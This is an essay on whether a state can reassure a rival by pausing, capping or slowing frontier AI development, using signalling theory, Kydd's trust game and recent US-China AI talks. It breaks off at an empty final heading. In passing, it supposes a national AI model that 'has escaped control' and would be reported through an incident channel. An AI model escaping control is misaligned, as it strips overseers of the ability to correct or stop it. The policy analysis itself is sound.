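# Can a state show peaceful intent by pausing or capping AI without endangering itself?

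## Why promises of AI restraint do not reassure a rival

In international relations, reassurance is a state's effort to convince another state that it does not intend to attack or dominate it. Governments have tried it with troop withdrawals, arms cuts and public pledges. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes reassurance an issue again because the United States and China are both building systems that could shift the balance of power between them, and some researchers want one side to slow down, partly to gain the other's trust.

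Suppose the US government announces that for six months no American company will train a model more capable than today's best, and adds that it seeks no advantage over anyone. Officials in Beijing could read this in three ways, all consistent with everything they can observe. The US government may mean it and be ready to accept lasting limits on both sides. It may want China to relax while it prepares to resume at a better moment. Or the American laboratories may have wanted the time for their own reasons, as Anthropic did when it put off training its next model in November 2026 to improve security and alignment (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

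Lifland (2026) makes a similar proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

### The security dilemma and two kinds of state

When a state makes itself safer, it often makes its rivals less safe, even when it means them no harm. The rivals can see its missiles or data centres but not its motives, so they build their own, which the first state takes as a threat. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Because of it, two states can end up in a race even when both would be content to leave each other alone.

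Motives are harder to show with AI than with many older technologies. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage gives two reasons: the same system can serve harmless and harmful ends, and the information that would prove an AI project harmless may also reveal secrets about security or intellectual property. He expects that without such proof, more developers and militaries will cut corners on safety for fear of being overtaken.

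The danger may go beyond haste to war. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what happens if foreign governments come to believe that AI will give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the power to get its way in every field indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible. But a government that fears it enough might still start a war to prevent it, so the United States would have reason to calm that fear even if it is unfounded.

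A benign state prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a rival's restraint, while a greedy state prefers the reverse. (Patell and Guest call such states "restrained" and "aggressive", and the political scientist Andrew Kydd built a model of trust on a similar contrast.) Racing does not reveal which kind a state is, because a benign state will also race if it believes its rival is greedy.

A benign state will promise restraint because it wants its rival to hold back too, and a greedy state will make the same promise because a rival that holds back is easier to exploit. Since Beijing would hear the same words from either kind of government, the promise gives it no reason to change its view of the other side's intentions. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", meaning statements a government can make without giving anything up. They do see some value in diplomacy,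 because officials who stress the same aims over years give noisy evidence of what they want. Governments can also use the channels those officials build to make more substantial commitments later.

Making the promise in public helps somewhat, because a leader who breaks it may lose standing at home and abroad. Patell and Guest doubt that this loss would be large enough to make a promise of AI restraint credible. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to gain by it, and a state with overwhelming power would have less reason to fear other countries' disapproval. Even an honest promise may not outlast the government that made it, so Beijing could believe the current president and still worry about the next one.

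In the American case, it is also unclear whose promise counts, because companies, not the government, build the leading models. Foreign observers may not distinguish between the two. According to research cited by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An observer who thinks this way would probably discount a government's pledge if the companies carried on as before.

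### What makes a signal costly

Words that both greedy and benign states would say are worthless as evidence of intent. A benign state can instead send a costly signal, which is an action that a greedy state would find harder to take. If the action is equally hard for both kinds of state, it doesn't help a rival distinguish them, however large the sacrifice.

The standard illustration comes from the labour market. *Signalling* (Rasmusen 2005), a textbook chapter that builds on work by the economist Michael Spence, describes workers who produce either 2 or 5.5 units of output and whom employers cannot tell apart. Education adds nothing to output, but it costs the weaker workers 4 and the stronger workers about 1.45. Employers pay 5.5 to workers with an education and 2 to those without. Stronger workers gain by studying, because they are left with about 4.05 after the cost of education, compared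 with 2 if they don't study. Weaker workers would be left with only 1.5, so they don't study. Employers can therefore infer ability from education.

In the education example, schooling would reveal ability even if it cost the stronger worker nothing, provided that it cost the weaker worker enough. Similarly, a benign state might reassure a rival with little sacrifice if it could find a step that a greedy state would hate to take. But when Rasmusen raises the stronger worker's output from 5.5 to 12 and leaves the weaker worker's cost of education at 4, the reward for passing as a strong worker becomes so large that the weaker worker gets educated too, and education reveals nothing. A step that distinguishes benign states from greedy ones when little is at stake can fail in the same way when a state has more to gain from deceiving its rival, and a decisive advantage in AI would be a very large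 gain.

Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a given step should change a state's trust in its rival. Let t be that trust, the probability the state assigns to its rival being benign. Let b be the probability that a benign rival would take the step, and g the probability that a greedy one would. Suppose t is 0.5 and a pause would cost either kind of rival $50 billion, but both kinds think the trust they would gain is worth the money, so b and g are both 0.9. Seeing the pause would then leave t at 0.5, because both kinds of rival are equally likely to pause.

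Trust after the step = (t × b) / (t × b + (1 − t) × g)

= (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

The observer's trust does not change. The $50 billion is not part of the calculation, and could affect the result only by making one kind of state less willing to pause than the other. If the same pause deterred most greedy states, so that g fell to 0.1, trust would rise to 0.9.

A step does not reassure a rival merely because it is unusual. In another version of Rasmusen's example, one worker in a thousand receives a free education, regardless of ability. An employer who expects nobody to study will rarely meet an educated worker, but on meeting one still considers him equally likely to have high or low ability. Similarly, an unprecedented pause would not be evidence of peaceful intent if peaceful and hostile states were equally likely to make one.

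A greedy state engages in mimicry when it takes the same restrained step as a benign state in order to be trusted later. A separating step is one that benign states take and greedy states refuse.

### Four ways to pay

Costly signals also differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The political scientist James Fearon described two kinds of signal in 1997. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, showed that these two distinctions produce four kinds, including Fearon's two. Quek's examples mostly concern threats. Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an instalment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because a state that has built them loses less if it goes to war.

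*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to apply the scheme to AI.

| Kind of signal | Definition | AI example in CSET's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | The sender pays now and cannot recover the money, whatever it does next | Large investments in testing facilities |
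| Instalment costs | The sender pays later, at once or over time, whatever it does next | Continuing to account for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | The sender pays now and can offset the cost later by keeping its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal by what the sender would lose by backing down. This definition fits tying hands well but sunk costs badly, because the sender bears those whether or not it backs down. The table also does not show whether any of its examples would distinguish a benign state from a greedy one. A government seeking dominance would have its own reasons to build testing facilities and to want models it can understand.

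Patell and Guest think sunk and instalment costs are poor tools for reassuring rivals when a state is on its way to a decisive advantage. Greedy and benign states both want to avoid a preventive war while they build, but the greedy state wants this more because it also gains the chance to dominate afterwards. It will therefore accept any such cost that a benign state would accept. Tying hands and reducible costs are better in principle because they penalise a state that breaks its word. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it turned on its rivals. But the penalty would have to exceed what a greedy state expects to gain from betrayal, and Patell and Guest are unsure that anyone could make it large enough. They are more hopeful where the rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States is about to get one, because partial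 reassurance may then be enough to prevent a war.

Their verdict does not settle whether a pause would reassure a rival, because Patell and Guest ask how a state could reassure others while still acquiring powerful AI and leave aside the option of not building it. The months lost to a pause are a sunk cost, which a greedy state might accept for the reason just given. But a pause also holds back the capability that the rival fears, which burning the same amount of money would not do.

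### Cost, irreversibility and exposure

A step toward restraint can require a state to give something up, be hard to undo, and leave the state worse off if its rival does not show the same restraint. Discussions of restraint often treat these three properties as one, perhaps because scrapping a missile force has all three. Steps in AI often have one without the others.

Suppose a government orders its data centres to leave half of their AI chips idle for a year. This is expensive, because the chips lose value as newer ones appear and the work they would have done goes undone. But operators can switch the chips back on the same day the government changes its mind, and the losses so far do not commit the government to keeping them idle.

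Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is irreversible because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. If the model is two years old and no longer earns its owner money, publishing its weights sacrifices almost nothing and exposes the state to very little risk. Publishing the weights of the state's best model would give away its lead to a rival.

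In a third case, a pause mainly exposes the state to being overtaken. Suppose the leading state halts work for six weeks while its rival is five weeks behind. The pause costs little money and the state can resume whenever it likes, but the rival may be ahead by then.

A state that wants to limit its risk has to ask how exposed a step would leave it and how much of a loss it could recover. Knowing that the step requires a large sacrifice, or that it is permanent, does not answer either question. The rival also learns little from these facts until it can work out how willing a greedy state would have been to take the same step.

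### Pauses, caps and waiting periods

Most proposals for slowing AI use one of three instruments. A training pause halts or delays the training of a new frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as the best systems of its day. A pause may also cover other research, which can greatly change how much a developer gives up. A compute cap limits the computing power used for a single training run or for AI research as a whole. Work continues under a cap, but on a smaller scale than the developer could afford. A waiting period is a set time during which a new model may not be used to build more capable ones. It is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

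How much a state risks by pausing or capping AI depends partly on how far ahead it is. At the end of 2026, American developers lead Chinese ones by roughly six months to a year. Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. CAISI, an evaluation unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found a similar average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

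Whether the gap is widening or narrowing is less certain. In September 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Castillo, 2026), quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile". By December, a Chinese AI entrepreneur was asking why the Americans had pulled ahead again (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*). On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth before the firm introduced harder tests in late October, so some of its drop reflects the change in tests. 祁 thinks the new tests exposed a gap that the old ones had hidden.

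Months may also be the wrong measure of the American lead. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real lead is a roughly ninefold advantage in computing power for AI, which a pause in training would not by itself give up.

Lifland expects that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so on this view a pause has to include China. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. To guard against that, Lifland would resume development if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. But a greedy state could also safely begin a pause that it can end whenever it likes, so beginning one doesn't show peaceful intent. The dispute is over whether there is any first step that a greedy state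 would refuse but that a benign state could take and recover from if its rival exploited it.

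## The case for starting with small, reversible steps

A state that is unsure of its rival's motives can begin with a step so small that the rival would gain little by exploiting it, and go further only if the rival responds. Suppose a rival could do 100 units of damage by exploiting full restraint. A first step that puts 5% of this at stake (α = 0.05) limits the damage to 5 units. If the state can win back 80% of the loss by reversing the step (r = 0.8), it ends up only 1 unit worse off. Even a government that thinks its rival is probably greedy could accept that risk, and it might learn something from the rival's response before it has to risk more.

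### Osgood's plan for reversing an arms race

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known version of this idea in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, short for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. Osgood pointed out that an arms race is a series of unilateral steps in which each side builds without waiting for an agreement and the other responds by building too. He proposed reducing tension the same way, with one side taking conciliatory steps without waiting for an agreement and inviting the other to reciprocate.

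Under GRIT, a government says publicly that it wants to reduce tension, announces its first step in advance and invites the rival to respond in some way. It then takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything in return. The step should be unambiguous and easy for the rival to check. If the rival doesn't respond, the government continues with small steps for a while, because the rival may at first suspect a trick. It takes larger risks only when the rival reciprocates. If the rival tries to take advantage, the government resists just enough to restore the previous position.

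Osgood also insisted that the government keep its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional forces to meet an attack. Keeping them makes the plan safe, because a rival facing an intact deterrent cannot turn a small concession into a victory.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The country had finished a large series of such tests the year before, so it gave up little by stopping, and it could resume at any time. Ten days later Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the episode as a trial of this kind of strategy in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only months earlier, so it is hard to know how much Kennedy's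 announcement contributed to the agreements.

A state that holds back on AI can still restart if it keeps its chips, engineers and unfinished models. This ability is the closest equivalent in AI to Osgood's deterrent, but it protects the state only if the state can notice a betrayal and catch up in time.

### How fast the stakes can rise

Economists have studied a similar problem in lending and business, where one party doesn't know whether the other will cheat. In a 1985 model by Joel Sobel, a lender gradually increases its loans to a borrower who may be a friend or an enemy. Joel Watson later showed that partners who mean well can always build lasting cooperation by starting small, however strongly each suspects at first that the other will cheat.

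Hua and Watson's *Starting small in project choice* (2022) gives a version that fits AI restraint fairly well. In each round, the first player chooses a stake between zero and one, and the second player chooses whether to cooperate or betray. If the second player cooperates, both gain an amount equal to the stake and play another round. If it betrays, it gains more and the first player loses, both in proportion to the stake, and the relationship ends. Only the second player knows how much it would gain by betraying.

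Suppose the first player is a state deciding how far to restrain its AI development, and the second is its rival. Both value a gain in the next round at 90% of the same gain today, so cooperating forever at full stakes is worth 10. A benign rival would gain only 5 by betraying at full stakes, so it keeps cooperating. A greedy rival would gain 20, so it will betray at some point. The state would lose 15 if betrayed at full stakes, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is benign.

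| Schedule of stakes | What a greedy rival does | First state's result if the rival is greedy | First state's result if the rival is benign | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full from the start | Betrays in round 1 | −15 | +10 | −2.5 |
| One tenth, then full | Waits and betrays in round 2 | −13.4 | +9.1 | −2.15 |
| One tenth, rising 5% a round | Betrays in round 1 | −1.5 | +1.76 | +0.13 |

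Starting at one tenth of full stakes achieves very little if the next round is at full stakes. The greedy rival could take 2 in the first round, but by waiting one round it gets 18.1 (0.1 from cooperating, then 20 discounted to 18). If the stakes rise by only 5%, waiting is worth 1.99, slightly less than the 2 it could take immediately. It therefore betrays while the stakes are low, and the first state loses 1.5 instead of 15. With these numbers, waiting is better for the rival if the stakes rise by more than about 5.6% a round.

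At 5% a round, however, it takes 48 increases to raise the stakes from one tenth to full. The first state will also be tempted to jump to full stakes after round 1, because if a greedy rival would have betrayed by then, a rival that cooperated must be benign. But a greedy rival that expects this jump will cooperate in round 1 too. Hua and Watson address this by letting the first player revise its plan as it learns and by allowing many degrees of greed instead of one. They find that when rounds are short, the stakes still start small and rise gradually to full.

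Some experiments support starting small. Hua and Watson cite a 2019 study by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson in which people playing a two-round prisoner's dilemma could set the stakes themselves, and used low stakes at the start to achieve cooperation. In another 2019 experiment, by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, players who were very unsure of each other built trust when they could start with low stakes and raise them. Players in these games could see whether their partner had cheated, but governments watching each other's AI projects often cannot.

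### Longer gaps between AI releases

A post on the online forum LessWrong, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, proposes that AI companies slow down gradually. Each company would delay its next frontier model by perhaps two weeks. The required delay would grow by another two weeks after each release, up to an agreed ceiling of, say, 12 or 24 weeks. Companies would use the time for safety tests, including tests by outsiders. If one company broke the agreement, the others could shorten their delays again.

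The post puts the current pace at one release every four to six weeks. A company that releases every five weeks would move to gaps of seven, nine, eleven and then twelve weeks, reaching the lower ceiling in about nine months. Reaching the 24-week ceiling would take about three years. The post compares this schedule to the New START nuclear arms treaty, which gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its main limits.

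Anyone can see release dates, so outsiders could monitor the agreement without inspecting data centres. But a company can train a model on schedule, use it internally to build the next one and delay only its release. A rival government worried about American power would care more about the models inside the laboratories than about when customers get them.

The schedule is also a poor test of motives. The added delay doubles from two weeks to four at the second release, so the stakes may rise much faster than in the 5% example. A company that planned to cheat would probably comply at first, then stop when its competitors were waiting longest. According to the post, Chinese companies would probably lose little from the first delays because they are already months behind. That would make them easier to recruit, but their agreement would be weak evidence of restraint.

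### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Washington and Beijing have taken small steps, mostly talks. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, which Carnegie Endowment (2023) described as a "modest deliverable" with no clear form or substance. After President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue but gave no date. The United States had made no matching announcement when CSIS, a Washington think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

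Recent trade measures came closer to what Osgood had in mind. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States eased export controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026. Each government gave the other something it wanted and could later reverse its own concession.

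The AI talks became more formal in September. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

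The next exchange was due in November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which events the incident channel would cover. Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that this was still unexplained, and that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

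Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, a shared testing method or a working incident channel, so the November exchange may have consisted only of the leaders' conversation.

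This is a weak start by Osgood's standards. The governments announced their intentions publicly and both took part, but neither can check whether the other keeps a human in charge of military decisions. They have not agreed on what the "minimum guardrails" contain, and neither side held back any AI development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. On returning, Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

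Some observers think the two governments should begin with easier subjects. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng's (2026) *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, suggested that progress on farm trade could "build more mutual trust". A farm deal might improve relations generally, but it would reveal little about either government's plans for AI, because a government that hoped to dominate its rival through AI would still have good reasons to trade soybeans.

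### If a greedy state takes the same steps

One objection is that a greedy state can also attend a dialogue, answer a hotline and delay a model by two weeks without giving up its larger aims.

Suppose a benign rival would match a small step 95% of the time and a greedy one 85% of the time. If a state starts out 50% confident that its rival is benign, one match raises that to only 53%. Ten matches would raise it to about 75% if each were an independent test, but they probably aren't. A greedy rival that has decided to mimic a benign one will match all ten, so the later matches add little evidence after the first.

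Defenders of small steps can accept this, because they don't rely only on what each step reveals about motives. An incident channel is useful even between two greedy states if neither wants a war by accident. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared rules for reporting incidents, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. For similar reasons, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing before a crisis occurs.

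Small steps also test whether the rival will reciprocate. In the example above, a refusal would lower trust from 0.5 to 0.25, a much larger change than a match produces. A government that will not make even a small concession is probably unwilling to make a large one, and it is better to learn this before giving up anything important. Some steps may become harder tests over time. With a channel for reporting AI incidents, for example, a government must reveal a weakness to its main competitor the first time it reports that one of its own models has escaped control. A state that reports promptly, when it could have hidden the incident, provides better evidence of its intentions than one that has only agreed to set up the channel.

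Small steps can also prepare governments for larger ones. Even two governments that trusted each other completely could not agree on a compute cap right away, because they would first have to decide which training runs count, how to measure them and whom to call about a suspected breach. Officials can begin that work while little is at stake. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even these.

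Finally, mimicry has some value while it lasts. A greedy state waiting for a better moment to betray its rival must match the rival's restraint until then. In Hua and Watson's model, the first player gains in every round before the betrayal.

This is a good defence when the main danger is misunderstanding, or when two benign states distrust each other and have years to improve relations. It is much weaker if the steps never grow. Repeated dialogues do not prepare anyone for a compute cap unless officials eventually discuss compute, and a government can use talks to appear cooperative while it races. The defence is also weaker if cheating goes undetected, because the starting-small models assume that the first player sees a betrayal and stops. A rival that can train an AI system in secret can cheat and still collect the benefits of apparent cooperation.

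### When the race may end first

Starting small is safe because the stakes grow slowly, but that slowness is a problem if AI progress is fast. If each round in the earlier example lasted a month, stakes rising by 5% a round would take four years to reach their full level. Reaching it in two years would require increases of about 10% a month, and at that rate a greedy rival would do better to wait. Even two years is longer than the American lead over China, so the race could look very different before restraint was large enough to matter.

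States that expect the race to end early will also behave differently. Suppose each round has a one in four chance of deciding the race and ending all later gains from cooperation. Cooperating at full stakes is then worth about 3 instead of 10. The greedy rival has less reason to wait, which might expose it sooner. But the benign rival could gain 5 by betrayal, so it now prefers to betray as well. It has the same preferences as before but expects cooperation to end sooner, so a betrayal no longer shows that a rival was greedy from the start.

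Near the end of a race, a small first step may also be impossible. In the models, the damage from betrayal shrinks in proportion to the stake, so one tenth of the restraint brings one tenth of the loss. That assumption is plausible for a two-week delay when both sides are years from any decisive capability. But if the leader is two weeks ahead of its rival and close to such a capability, the same delay could make it lose the race.

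A government that wants to use small steps therefore has good reason to start early, while it can still recover from a mistake. It also needs to know what the steps are leading to. If too little time is left to increase the steps gradually, it may have to consider a larger first step that a greedy state would refuse to take, and accept more risk.

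## The case for steps a greedy state would refuse

A larger first step is harder for a greedy state to fake, but it does a benign state more harm if the rival exploits it. Some realist scholars of international relations conclude that reassurance almost never works. In their view, a greedy state will copy any step that is safe enough for a benign state, and any step it would refuse is too risky for a benign state to take. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, call this objection a "Goldilocks problem".

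Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that a step of the right size always exists. He developed the argument in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, where he wrote that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Both kinds of state lose if a rival exploits their restraint. But holding back also means giving up a chance to exploit the rival, which only a greedy state wants. A benign state is therefore always somewhat more willing to take the risk.

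Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to end the Cold War. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. A Soviet leader who only wanted to lull the West could have made the same offer. In Kydd's account, Gorbachev won American cooperation only with larger concessions, such as withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. A leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would have wanted to keep those troops in place.

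### Kydd's two-round game

In Kydd's game, two states choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. After each sees what the other did, both choose again. Each state knows whether it is itself benign or greedy, but has only a level of trust, t, that its rival is benign. The version that Yoder and Haynes describe has these second-round payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a greedy state |
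|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 2 | 1 |
| This state races while its rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both states race | 0 | 0 |
| This state holds back while its rival races | −1 | −1 |

The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, the first-step stake. If α is 0.4, a state that holds back while its rival races loses 0.4 in the first round, compared with 1 in the second. For AI, the first round might be a months-long halt to research, and the second a years-long compute cap.

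The first round separates benign states from greedy ones if benign states hold back and greedy states race. Two benign states then recognise each other and hold back again in the second round. If either state raced in the first round, both race in the second. This pattern lasts only if a greedy state would be worse off pretending to be benign and a benign state would be worse off racing.

Consider the greedy state first. If its rival is benign, mimicry brings it α from mutual restraint when it could have had 2α from exploitation. If its rival is greedy, mimicry brings it −α when it could have had 0. So mimicry costs α in either case. The reward comes in the second round, when a benign rival trusts the mimic and holds back, and the mimic gains 2 by racing. This happens only if the rival is in fact benign, so the expected reward is 2t. A greedy state refuses the step when the cost is at least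 as large as the reward:

α ≥ 2t

A benign state makes a different calculation. If its rival is benign, holding back brings it 2α in the first round, compared with α from racing, and a further 2 in the second round. If its rival is greedy, holding back costs it α. It accepts the step when the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss:

t(α + 2) ≥ (1 − t)α

Collecting the terms in α gives 2t ≥ (1 − 2t)α. For trust below one half, this means:

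α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

Suppose t is 0.2 and α is 0.5. A greedy state would lose 0.5 by mimicking a benign one, for an expected reward of 0.4, so it races. A benign state expects to gain 0.5 by holding back (0.2 × 2.5) and to lose 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), so it holds back. But with the small step from the earlier example, where α is 0.05, a greedy state would lose only 0.05 for the same expected reward of 0.4, so it would take that step.

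| Trust (t) | Smallest step a greedy state refuses | Largest step a benign state accepts | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

The range never closes, because dividing 2t by a number smaller than one always gives more than 2t. This is the mathematical basis for Kydd's optimism. But the range's width, 4t² / (1 − 2t), shrinks much faster than trust does. Halving trust from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the width by about four fifths.

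At very low trust, the range is too narrow to be practical. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations may have trust this low. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. An American government that saw a 5% chance that China was benign would need a first step worth between 10% and 11% of the later one. Nobody can measure the stakes of an AI pause that precisely. Even when Yoder and Haynes told laboratory players the exact stakes, benign pairs cooperated much less often than the model predicts.

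### Why lower trust calls for a smaller step

In Kydd's game, suspicious states need a smaller sacrifice than trusting states do before they believe each other. A greedy state benefits from imitating a benign one only if its rival is benign and can be betrayed later. If it thinks its rival is almost certainly greedy too, it expects little benefit from winning that rival's trust, so even a modest sacrifice deters it.

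The range narrows because the two kinds of state differ only in how they would treat a benign rival. Against a greedy rival, both lose α by holding back. When trust is low, this danger matters most to both, so they behave almost alike.

The right size for a state's step therefore depends on how much that state trusts its rival. Suppose Washington's trust in Beijing is 0.1 and Beijing's trust in Washington is 0.2. The workable range for α is then 0.20 to 0.25 for Washington and 0.40 to 0.67 for Beijing, so no single value works for both. A joint pause would have to put more at stake for Beijing, relative to the later agreement, than for Washington. Yoder and Haynes note that Kydd's main conclusions still hold when trust is unequal. But negotiators would have to design an uneven step, and each side would have to guess how much the other trusts it.

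In a related model, from *Online Appendix for Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* (Buzard and Horne 2024), the smallest convincing concession also rises with trust. The two kinds of state differ in patience, and only the patient kind can sustain cooperation. The smallest concession that an impatient state will not copy equals the level of trust multiplied by the sum of what a state gains from a trusting partner and what it suffers from a hostile one. Buzard and Horne add that a more powerful country would have to concede more, because it could take more by betraying its partner. If that applies to AI, the leading state has to make the larger concession.

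In their model, a state can make a concession by giving its rival something useful or by destroying something of its own. A gift helps build a partnership if the rival is friendly, but an unfriendly rival can turn it to military use. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, a benign state whose trust in its rival is below one half does better to destroy something of its own. With AI, such a state would do better to leave its own chips idle than to give chips or models to its rival.

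### When the step is the wrong size

If trust is at least one half and the first step is small, both kinds of state hold back in the first round. A benign state is confident enough to continue without further evidence, and a greedy state cooperates so that it can betray the other later. For example, two governments on fairly good terms might agree to test new AI models before release, and both might comply. If they then agreed to a compute cap, a greedy government would break it, and the other government could not have predicted this from its record on testing.

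Endorsing restraint without practising it requires even less sacrifice. Before the US-China talks of September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that two AI companies had endorsed a slower pace but neither had begun a formal pause.

If trust is below one half and the step is still too small, the result is partial mimicry, in which benign states hold back and greedy states sometimes do too. If every greedy state held back, restraint would be no evidence of good intentions, so benign states would refuse to continue and greedy states would gain nothing from mimicry. If none did, restraint would prove good intentions, and a greedy state would gain a lot by mimicking. Suppose trust is 0.2 and a quarter of greedy states mimic. Seeing restraint then raises a state's trust to 0.5 (0.2 / [0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25]), which is just enough for a benign state to consider taking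 the larger step.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) finds a similar balance in a model of a security dilemma that passes from one generation to the next. When reassurance requires a moderate sacrifice, well-meaning states offer it selectively after alarming events, and hostile states copy them just often enough to keep observers undecided.

In AI policy, partial mimicry might occur if a state halted large training runs for a few months but continued other research. Some hostile governments would think the halt worth matching and others would not. A government that saw its rival halt would have good reason to trust it more than before, but also to hesitate over a compute cap. It might approve one joint measure and reject the next, which would be a sensible response to weak evidence even if outsiders called it confusion.

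If the first step is too large for the level of trust, benign and greedy states both race from the start. At a trust of 0.2 and an α of 1, a benign state that held back would expect to gain 0.6 and lose 0.8, so it would refuse. Its refusal would not reveal its motives, because a greedy state would refuse as well.

Public argument about an AI moratorium in September 2026 looked much like this. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not adopt one without losing its edge to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop were both meant to contain China. In Kydd's game, two benign governments with such views could both race, and each would take the other's racing as confirmation of its suspicions.

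Both states may race even when the step is exactly the right size. If each expects the other to race whatever happens, each expects to lose by holding back. Kydd, and later Yoder and Haynes, set this outcome aside because states that trust each other enough should be able to settle on a better one. It is far from certain that Washington and Beijing could do so, since neither has said what action by the other it would accept as proof of peaceful intent. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Even a government that agreed would still need to know that the other did too.

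### Steps that a state can undo

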